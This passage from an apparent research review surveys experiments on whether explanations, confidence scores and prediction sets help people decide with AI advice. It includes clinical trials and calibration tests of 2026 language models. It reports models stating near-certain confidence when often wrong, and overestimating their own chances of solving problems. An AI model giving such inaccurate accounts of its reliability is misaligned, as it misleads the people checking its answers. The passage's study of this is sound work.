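| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 8 (4 to 11) |
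| Random words | 7 (3 to 10) |

Random highlights helped nearly as much as real ones, even though they contain no information about the model or the review. The intervals overlap so much that real highlights may have helped little or no more than random ones.

The likely reason is that highlights of any kind made people follow the model more often. A rough calculation shows how much that alone could raise accuracy. Suppose people get 51 percent right when they decide for themselves and 87 percent right when they follow the model, and that they choose at random when to follow it. They would get about 62 percent right if they followed it 31 percent of the time, and about 72 percent right if they followed it 58 percent of the time. Accuracy would rise by 10 points without anyone getting better at spotting the model's mistakes.

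Lai and Tan's participants trusted the model's right answers more than its wrong ones. But they also trusted the model more after reading any statement about its accuracy, even one suggesting that it performed poorly, so people like them would do badly with a less accurate model.

### Reviews and reasoning questions with a more equal partner

Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used systems that were much more accurate than the people they advised. Explanations brought people closer to the system's accuracy, but the system would have done better still on its own. The table shows five of the experiments they listed.

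| Task | Measure | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Low blood oxygen | Ranking of risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| House prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

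When a system is much more accurate than the person using it, the person can do well by accepting all its answers and has few chances to correct it. So Bansal and colleagues measured how accurate people were on their own, then chose test questions on which the system was about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test.

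Everyone except those working alone saw the system's answer, and the comparison group also saw its confidence. Other groups received explanations as well. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that favoured the system's answer, or used two colours to mark the words for and against it. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments, because highlighting can't easily show that two statements contradict each other. Some explanations came from the software and others from human experts.

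People and the system together did better than either alone on every task. But adding explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the system's answer and its confidence. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people and 50 beer reviews suggests that this happens because a reader can stop at the highlighted praise and miss the complaint at the end, as with the film review in the previous section. Highlighting both sides weakened this effect but gave slightly worse results overall. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting evidence only for the system's answer when its confidence was high, and for both sides when it was low. This didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

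In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of the two review tasks, none of the eight estimates was larger than 2 percentage points in either direction. The worst result came from two-coloured highlights on beer reviews, which reduced accuracy by 2 points (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 3). They also found that most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect. People can tell whether a beer review is positive by reading it, so the highlights added little.

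### A simple model and an overpriced apartment

If attributions fall short because they summarise a complicated model, an interpretable model might work better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some people saw its full calculation, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from seeing the calculation.

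People who saw the full calculation with two features were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely, and seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload.

The models made some very large mistakes. For 11 of the 12 test apartments with a known price, the two-feature model's estimate was within about a third of that price. The model valued the other apartment at $1,190,000, 83 percent too high. The eight-feature model overpriced the same apartment by 69 percent.

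An interpretable model lets the user check the arithmetic, but in such a case the arithmetic is correct and the rule doesn't suit the apartment. To notice that, a person has to look at the apartment itself, and someone busy following a calculation may look less carefully. Interpretable models may still be useful to a developer or auditor who has time to study the rule and work out which kinds of apartment it would misprice, but the people in these experiments had to estimate one price after another.

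### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments had many versions, which gave 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured how well people and the system did separately and together.

Hedges' g allows results from different tasks to be compared by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explaining the system's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result.

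Relative skill mattered much more. The combination outperformed both people alone and the system alone when people were better than the system (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on dividing the work so that people and systems each do the part they are better at. Only three of the experiments had tried this.

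The result for explanations is an average over many kinds, from heatmaps to written arguments, and an average can be near zero even when some explanations help and others harm. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of systems that generate text or images, used AI agents to find and read the papers. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with a system than alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the system alone, and in these, people using the system again did worse than the better of the person or the system alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the system gave an explanation. That result is exploratory, and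 the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. As in the hotel experiment, people may also have gained by accepting more answers from a system that was better than they were.

### Learning from outcomes

In most experiments, people could not learn how often an odd-looking explanation accompanies a wrong answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers had versions that gave people the right answer after each case.

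Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without this outcome feedback. As before, a positive g means the person and the system together did better than either alone. The brackets here contain 95 percent credible intervals.

| Among experiments with explanations | Comparisons | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
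| Difference | | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Feedback made no clear difference when systems gave no explanation. This is what one would expect if people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. For instance, after seeing 20 X-rays with known diagnoses, a doctor might notice that the software is usually wrong when its heatmap covers the edge of the image.

The evidence is still thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and rests on only 24 comparisons. Berger and colleagues warn that the comparison is correlational, since none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks or recruit more motivated participants. The direction of the result did not change when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each characteristic recorded in the 2024 analysis, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones.

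In three studies with data on every case, people gradually came to agree more with a system that was better than they were, provided they received informative signals. But people could agree more with a good system without learning to catch its errors, so an experiment would have to measure the two separately.

Even if feedback helps, many decision-makers rarely get it. A radiologist may not hear for months whether a shadow was cancer, and the loan officer from the earlier example never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. An employer could avoid this problem by training staff on old cases with known outcomes.

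### Doctors and heatmaps

Doctors know much more about their task than online workers know about hotel reviews, so one might expect them to make better use of an attribution. In medical imaging, an attribution is usually a heatmap colouring the parts of a scan that most influenced the system's output.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study of 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which should have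 revealed that a biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without advice |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered only about 2 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). So the study doesn't establish that heatmaps help clinicians resist a biased model, and it rules out a benefit large enough to cancel the harm. The test favoured heatmaps, because the models had a definite fault of the kind that heatmaps should reveal. But the clinicians were answering an online survey, without a patient in front of them or a colleague to ask.

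Jin, Fatehi and colleagues found something similar with 35 neurosurgeons, who judged from brain scans whether a tumour was slow-growing or aggressive (*Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task*, 2024). The surgeons got 82.5 percent right alone, 87.7 percent after seeing the model's prediction and 88.5 percent after also seeing a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. According to the researchers, the surgeons improved mainly by moving towards the model's answers. The heatmap showed the areas the model had used but not which clinical features it had detected there, so the surgeons had little basis for rejecting a wrong prediction.

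One response to that complaint is to give doctors explanations in medical terms, as He and colleagues tried to do for insulin doses. They trained a neural network on the records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and found that standard attributions sometimes contradicted medical knowledge. Three specialists therefore reviewed the explanations, and the engineers turned their objections into mathematical penalties meant to keep the software from giving explanations that doctors considered unreasonable. Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with the finished system. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, although both groups felt more confident.

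The system shows a recommended dose as well as an explanation, and the neurosurgeons' results show how much a recommendation alone can influence a decision. The penalties also carry a risk, because they change the explanation but not the network that calculates the dose. If the network had learned something medically absurd, an explanation trained to look reasonable could hide the error that an unadjusted attribution might show. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the method makes explanations more plausible but may make them less faithful.

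In medical imaging, other kinds of explanation may work better than feature attributions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, clinicians gave better ratings and performed better when the software showed similar past cases or named medical concepts. Attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, and their effects on decisions were less clear. However, Ud Din and colleagues consider the research methodologically fragile, and they treated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

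### Making people think before they accept advice

If explanations mostly make people agree, designers could instead change when and how people receive advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from simulated software. Each of three versions added a step before people could accept a suggestion: making their own choice first, waiting for the software's answer, or clicking to see it. The researchers call these measures cognitive forcing.

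People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. The experiments with partial explanations in the previous section use the same idea.

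Requiring someone to decide first gives her an opinion to compare with the system's answer, but it doesn't show her which is right. It also takes time. A radiologist who must record a diagnosis before seeing the software's may lose much of the time the software was supposed to save. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, measures intended to improve reliance had a positive effect in 7 studies, a negative effect in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. These measures were of many kinds, so the counts don't show how well cognitive forcing in particular works.

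Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of their 22 studies used a sequence of steps. Commonly, people answered before they saw the advice and then decided whether to change their answer. In ordinary work, the advice is often on the screen from the start. If answering first reduces overreliance, some of these studies may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in practice.

### Which differences between domains hold up

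Experiments in different domains are hard to compare because their explanations, participants and system accuracy also differ. Cabrera and colleagues, in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, avoided most of these problems by using the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate systems for different tasks. Some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the system was on cases like the one in front of them. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right alone, the system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On photographs of birds, people got 81 percent right alone, the system 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

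Both tasks left room for improvement. If people and the system made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the time on hotel reviews and 95 percent on birds. People came much closer to that limit with birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system, which fits the other results in their analysis.

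Skill can't be the whole explanation, since a biased model misled the trained clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Another difference is whether the person can look directly at what the system has found. In colonoscopy, software marks a possible growth on the screen during the examination, and the doctor can look again at that spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 685 patients in which this software raised the share of patients with a detected growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, software support for reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

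Results were weaker for diagnosis from a full case history. In the only randomized trial of this kind that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. A suggested diagnosis may be harder to check than a marked spot on a screen, because the doctor may have to weigh the whole case again. The difference is similar to that between a maze answer with the route drawn and one without it.

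These trials compare doctors with and without a system, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks. GPT-4 is also much older than the models now available, though a better model's suggestions wouldn't automatically be easier to check. Even in detection, Sánchez found studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the software was wrong. One study compared the periods before and after four endoscopy centres in Poland adopted the software. Doctors' detection rate when they worked without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

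The results support a weaker conclusion for lending. Bansal and colleagues list one experiment on loan defaults, in which people with the model's help closed only about 68 percent of the gap between their own accuracy and the model's. To do better than the model, a loan officer needs information that it lacks, such as a letter from an employer confirming an applicant's new job. An attribution can at most show her whether the model gave much weight to the applicant's old job.

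## Confidence scores, prediction sets and abstention

Confidence scores can help people choose which cases to check. Suppose a radiologist has time to re-read 300 of 1,000 X-rays that software has labelled. She can sort them by confidence score and start with the lowest. Heatmaps wouldn't help her choose, because she would have to open every scan to see them. The earlier calculation of when checking is worth the effort can then use an estimated chance of error for each case instead of the system's average error rate.

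### Calibration and ranking

Sorting cases by confidence score only works if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Suppose software classifies each X-ray as showing pneumonia or not, and later tests establish the correct diagnosis. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 90% | 5 points |
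| 85% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |

The software is overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, or bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

In this example, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 6.5 points. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used this measure on the neural networks of its day, which were often badly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were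 both accurate and well calibrated. Because calibration varies between models, a buyer has to test the particular model.

Scores can be well calibrated and still not help a radiologist choose which scans to check. The software in the table is right on 780 of the 1,000 scans. If another program were also right on 780 but gave every scan a score of 78 percent, its calibration error would be zero. But the radiologist could only pick 300 scans at random, and they would contain about 66 of the 220 errors. The 300 lowest-scoring scans in the table contain 120 errors.

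The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Identical scores give 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and the scores in the table give 0.70. A developer could fix the table's calibration without changing the order of the scores, by changing every 95 to 90, every 85 to 80 and so on, but this kind of correction cannot rank cases that all have the same score.

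The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The software in the table scores 0.159 and the rival scores 0.172.

### Split conformal prediction

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers given in place of a single answer, and it is longer when the case is less certain. Conformal prediction chooses the lists so that they contain the right answer at a rate fixed in advance. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

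Split conformal prediction, a common version, sets aside calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. The steps below follow *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). The example has 99 calibration scans, three possible diagnoses and a target error rate of 10 percent.

1. Run the model on the 99 scans to get a probability for each diagnosis.
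2. Give each scan a score of 1 minus the probability of its true diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis 0.7, the score is 0.3. High scores mark bad misses.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration examples and α the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. For a new scan, list every diagnosis that would score 0.82 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.18.

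| New scan | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Chronic lung disease | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Pneumonia |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 | All three |

The new scan's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the true diagnosis is on the list. This is the coverage guarantee:

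P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee formally requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scans is equally likely. It holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces longer lists. The method also needs a minimum amount of data. With eight calibration scans, step 3 requires the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the guarantee holds only if the list includes every diagnosis.

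### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over all patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are under 80, and the lists contain the true diagnosis for 840 of them but for only 60 of the 100 older patients. The overall rate is 90 percent, although the lists omit the true diagnosis for four in ten of the older patients. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold among the cases with the longest lists, which are the ones a doctor would worry about most.

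A hospital with enough older patients could compute a separate threshold for them, but it can't do this for every individual. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case with arbitrary continuous data.

The 90 percent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold from any one set can easily have a true coverage of 87 or 93 percent.

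The guarantee fails if the data change. If the hospital buys a new scanner or a new virus arrives, the old scores no longer show how wrong the model is. Some versions of the guarantee allow for certain kinds of change, but to use them the hospital has to know how its patients have changed. Picking cases by hand also breaks the guarantee, a criticism Cresswell and colleagues make of an earlier experiment whose designers selected images the model had got wrong.

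### Abstention and referral

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, giving no answer and referring the case to a person. The next table applies this to the 1,000 pneumonia scans. The doctor reads the referred scans without the software. If she read all 1,000 this way, she would be right on 78 percent, the same as the software. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about which scans she gets wrong.

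| Lowest confidence at which the software answers | Scans it answers | Its error rate on those | Total errors if the doctor is equally good on all scans | Total errors if the doctor finds the same scans hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 22.0% | 220 | 220 |
| 75% | 900 | 18.9% | 192 | 220 |
| 85% | 700 | 14.3% | 166 | 220 |
| 95% | 400 | 10.0% | 172 | 220 |

A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, which is different from the coverage of a prediction set. As coverage falls from 100 to 40 percent, the software's error rate falls from 22 to 10 percent, and the number of scans the doctor has to read rises from zero to 600.

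If she is equally good on all scans, the best cut-off is 85 percent. With a higher cut-off, she takes over scans that the software reads slightly better than she does. If she struggles with the same scans as the software, no cut-off prevents any errors, even though the scores rank the scans as well as before.

### Confidence scores in experiments

The last column resembles the results of an experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020). They asked 72 online workers to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether people in 1994 US census records earned more than $50,000. To help the workers perform closer to the model's level, they gave them 20 practice cases with feedback and showed them how often people with each characteristic earned that much.

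Each participant then judged 40 cases, spread evenly over the model's confidence levels from 50 to 100 percent. For each case, they answered alone and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

Participants who didn't see the model's confidence score chose the model about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score chose the model significantly more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, even if they had to decide without seeing its answer. They used the score sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. The model was more accurate at every confidence level, so even its low-confidence answers were, on average, better than the participants' own.

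Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tried to give some participants an advantage. They removed marital status, the most important fact, from the model and told these participants that only they could see it. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases fell only from 84 to 83 percent.

Nine more people saw Shapley values instead of the confidence score. They chose the model no more often when it was confident than when it wasn't, and their accuracy didn't improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the comparable group with confidence scores was just as small, and its members chose the model significantly more often. This suggests that the score was easier to use, since people shown Shapley values have to work out how sure the model is from the lengths of about eight bars.

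Later experiments also found that a system's confidence affects people more than explanations do, but showed little gain in accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. The kind of explanation made no difference, but ratings were slightly higher when the system's certainty was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (about 5.6). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8 percent accurate after seeing the system's answer and 48.8 percent accurate after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that confidence displays did not explain differences in joint performance.

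Not every study found this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that in a question-answering game, the system's confidence barely predicted whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of confidence depended on the quality of the explanation. It also cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate with confidence scores than with the system's advice alone. Doctors can draw on their own knowledge, which the census workers mostly lacked.

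Badly calibrated scores can do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people ignored more of the advice from an underconfident system and gained less accuracy from it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the system's confidence. This improved some people's calibration and worsened that of others, who made more mistakes. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people observed in a system had a stronger effect on acceptance than the system's stated confidence.

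### Fitting the score to the person

A score can be well calibrated overall and still mislead a particular doctor. Suppose software gives 200 patients a 70 percent chance of pneumonia, and 140 of them have it. The doctor had already examined them and thought pneumonia likely in 100 and unlikely in the other 100. If 90 of the first group and 50 of the second have it, the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second, but she can't tell that from the score.

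*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested a remedy with 703 people playing an online card game. The researchers calibrated the system's confidence separately for different levels of the players' own confidence. In the pneumonia example, the doctor would see 90 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other. Players benefited more from the system after this adjustment, and in general they benefited more when its confidence was better aligned with theirs. Alignment here means that the system's confidence and the person's fit together so that she can combine them sensibly, not that both make the same mistakes. To make the adjustment, a developer needs many cases with known outcomes in which people recorded their confidence before seeing the advice.

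### Prediction sets in experiments

Cresswell and colleagues ran a pre-registered trial (one whose plan is published beforehand) with 450 online participants and three tasks. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the top-three lists but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

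People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they got 59.1 percent right with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three answers. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. They did not consistently make people faster.

The emotion model alone was right 67.2 percent of the time, far more often than the people it was helping. People with sets also did worse than the model alone on the names task, and beat it only on the photographs. The trial had no group that saw the model's best answer with a confidence score, so it can't show that a set is better than a score. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with a list of fixed length.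 On easy images, the sets were no better than either, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small, but the coverage guarantee may not hold for such images.

Prediction sets are difficult to use partly because they leave out useful information. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 55 percent chance of pneumonia and a 40 percent chance of heart failure can weigh the benefits and risks of treating each. The set "pneumonia, heart failure" doesn't show which is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that there is no single well-defined best way for a person to use such a set.

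### Confidence from language models

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model by reading the probability it gives to the words of its answer, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree in meaning, or by asking it to state a percentage. Only the last method both works with any chatbot and takes a single reply. Evidence is mixed on whether stated percentages or word probabilities are more accurate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which stated percentages did better, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models stated almost complete confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. A measure computed from the models' word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their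 stated confidence did.

Chatbot users normally don't see these scores and have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost as a result. Across its experiments, 301 participants read explanations from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

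| Model | AUC of the model's internal probability | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people reading the explanations did little better than chance. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the difference.

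Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a chatbot that expresses its uncertainty accurately. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers did not improve. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Like the census workers, they had no better answer to replace it with. Hedging that doesn't track accuracy is even less useful. Earlier research described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that hedging made people accept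 fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

The cause of the overconfident wording is unclear. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Training on people's preferences may reward long, persuasive explanations, or a model that has already produced an answer may go on to produce text that supports it.

### Results for models from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. One human volunteer with internet access and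 a minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5 percent right.

The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration are different qualities, since the most accurate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) was not the best calibrated. That example is weak, because the model's Brier score equals the best score to three decimal places. The volunteer is a better example, having made up for many wrong answers by expressing doubt in the right places.

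Refusals are a poor substitute for stated confidence. In this test, most refusals were on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions, in which extra training in step-by-step reasoning could make models worse at abstaining.

Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model's calibration, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, can differ from how well its scores rank answers by their likelihood of being right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the model's stated confidence averaged about 98 percent, but about 82 percent of its answers were right. For a person checking the answers, this 16-point gap matters less than the narrow range of scores. Almost all were between 90 and 100, so they gave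 little basis for choosing which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores and was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the more powerful Sol Ultra version to choose open geometry problems that it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. Its estimates averaged 61.7 percent for the 87 problems that remained after an audit, but it solved 9 of them (10.3 percent).

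| Estimated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The estimates were very poor as probabilities, but they ranked solved problems above unsolved ones better than chance would (AUC 0.71). A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with estimates of 75 percent or more would have got 4 of the 9 solutions with about a fifth of the attempts. This is only suggestive, because there were so few solutions and some of the problems were closely related. If the estimates had nothing to do with success, a group of 17 would still contain at least 4 of the 9 solutions about 7 percent of the time.

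### Choosing between a score and an explanation

A confidence score is more useful than an explanation when people have too many cases to check them all and see enough outcomes to learn whether the score ranks the cases well. An explanation is more useful when it lets them confirm a particular answer quickly, as when it shows the route through a maze. People can also use the score to choose which cases to check and the explanation to check each one faster.

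Flagging uncertain cases for a person doesn't help if the person fails on the same cases as the system and can't get more information. A hospital can check for this before buying the software by having its doctors read a sample of low-confidence scans without it. If they do no better than the software, sending them those scans will add work and catch few errors, and the hospital should order a different test for these patients instead.

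## Written reasoning, cited sources and proofs from language models

Besides an answer and a confidence score, a language model can write an argument for the answer, cite sources that a person can look up, or produce a formal proof that a computer can check. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The chatbot answers "no" and adds that Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. The reader can confirm in seconds that the answer follows from these figures, because 213 is less than half of 440. But this check doesn't show whether the figures are correct, and the chatbot could have invented both.

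If the chatbot also links to population statistics, she can check the figures. This takes longer because she has to open the page, find the number and decide whether to trust the publisher. The link may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

A program checks every step of a formal proof, so the reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author. But formal proofs exist only for statements that someone can write in a precise formal language, mostly in mathematics and software, and they can't establish facts such as the population of Brazil.

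### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested GPT-4's written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One randomly chosen group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

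In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, a 59-year-old woman had a painful, inflamed eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye and more masses in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye, which the step-by-step version diagnosed correctly and the list of five left out. But the step-by-step version included a weak step, headed "Pathological Confirmation". The case description said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, and gave no laboratory result. A radiologist who compared the step with the description could see that the step did not confirm the diagnosis.

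The table gives each group's accuracy relative to radiologists without advice, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. They contain ranges because the rates differed between right and wrong explanations.

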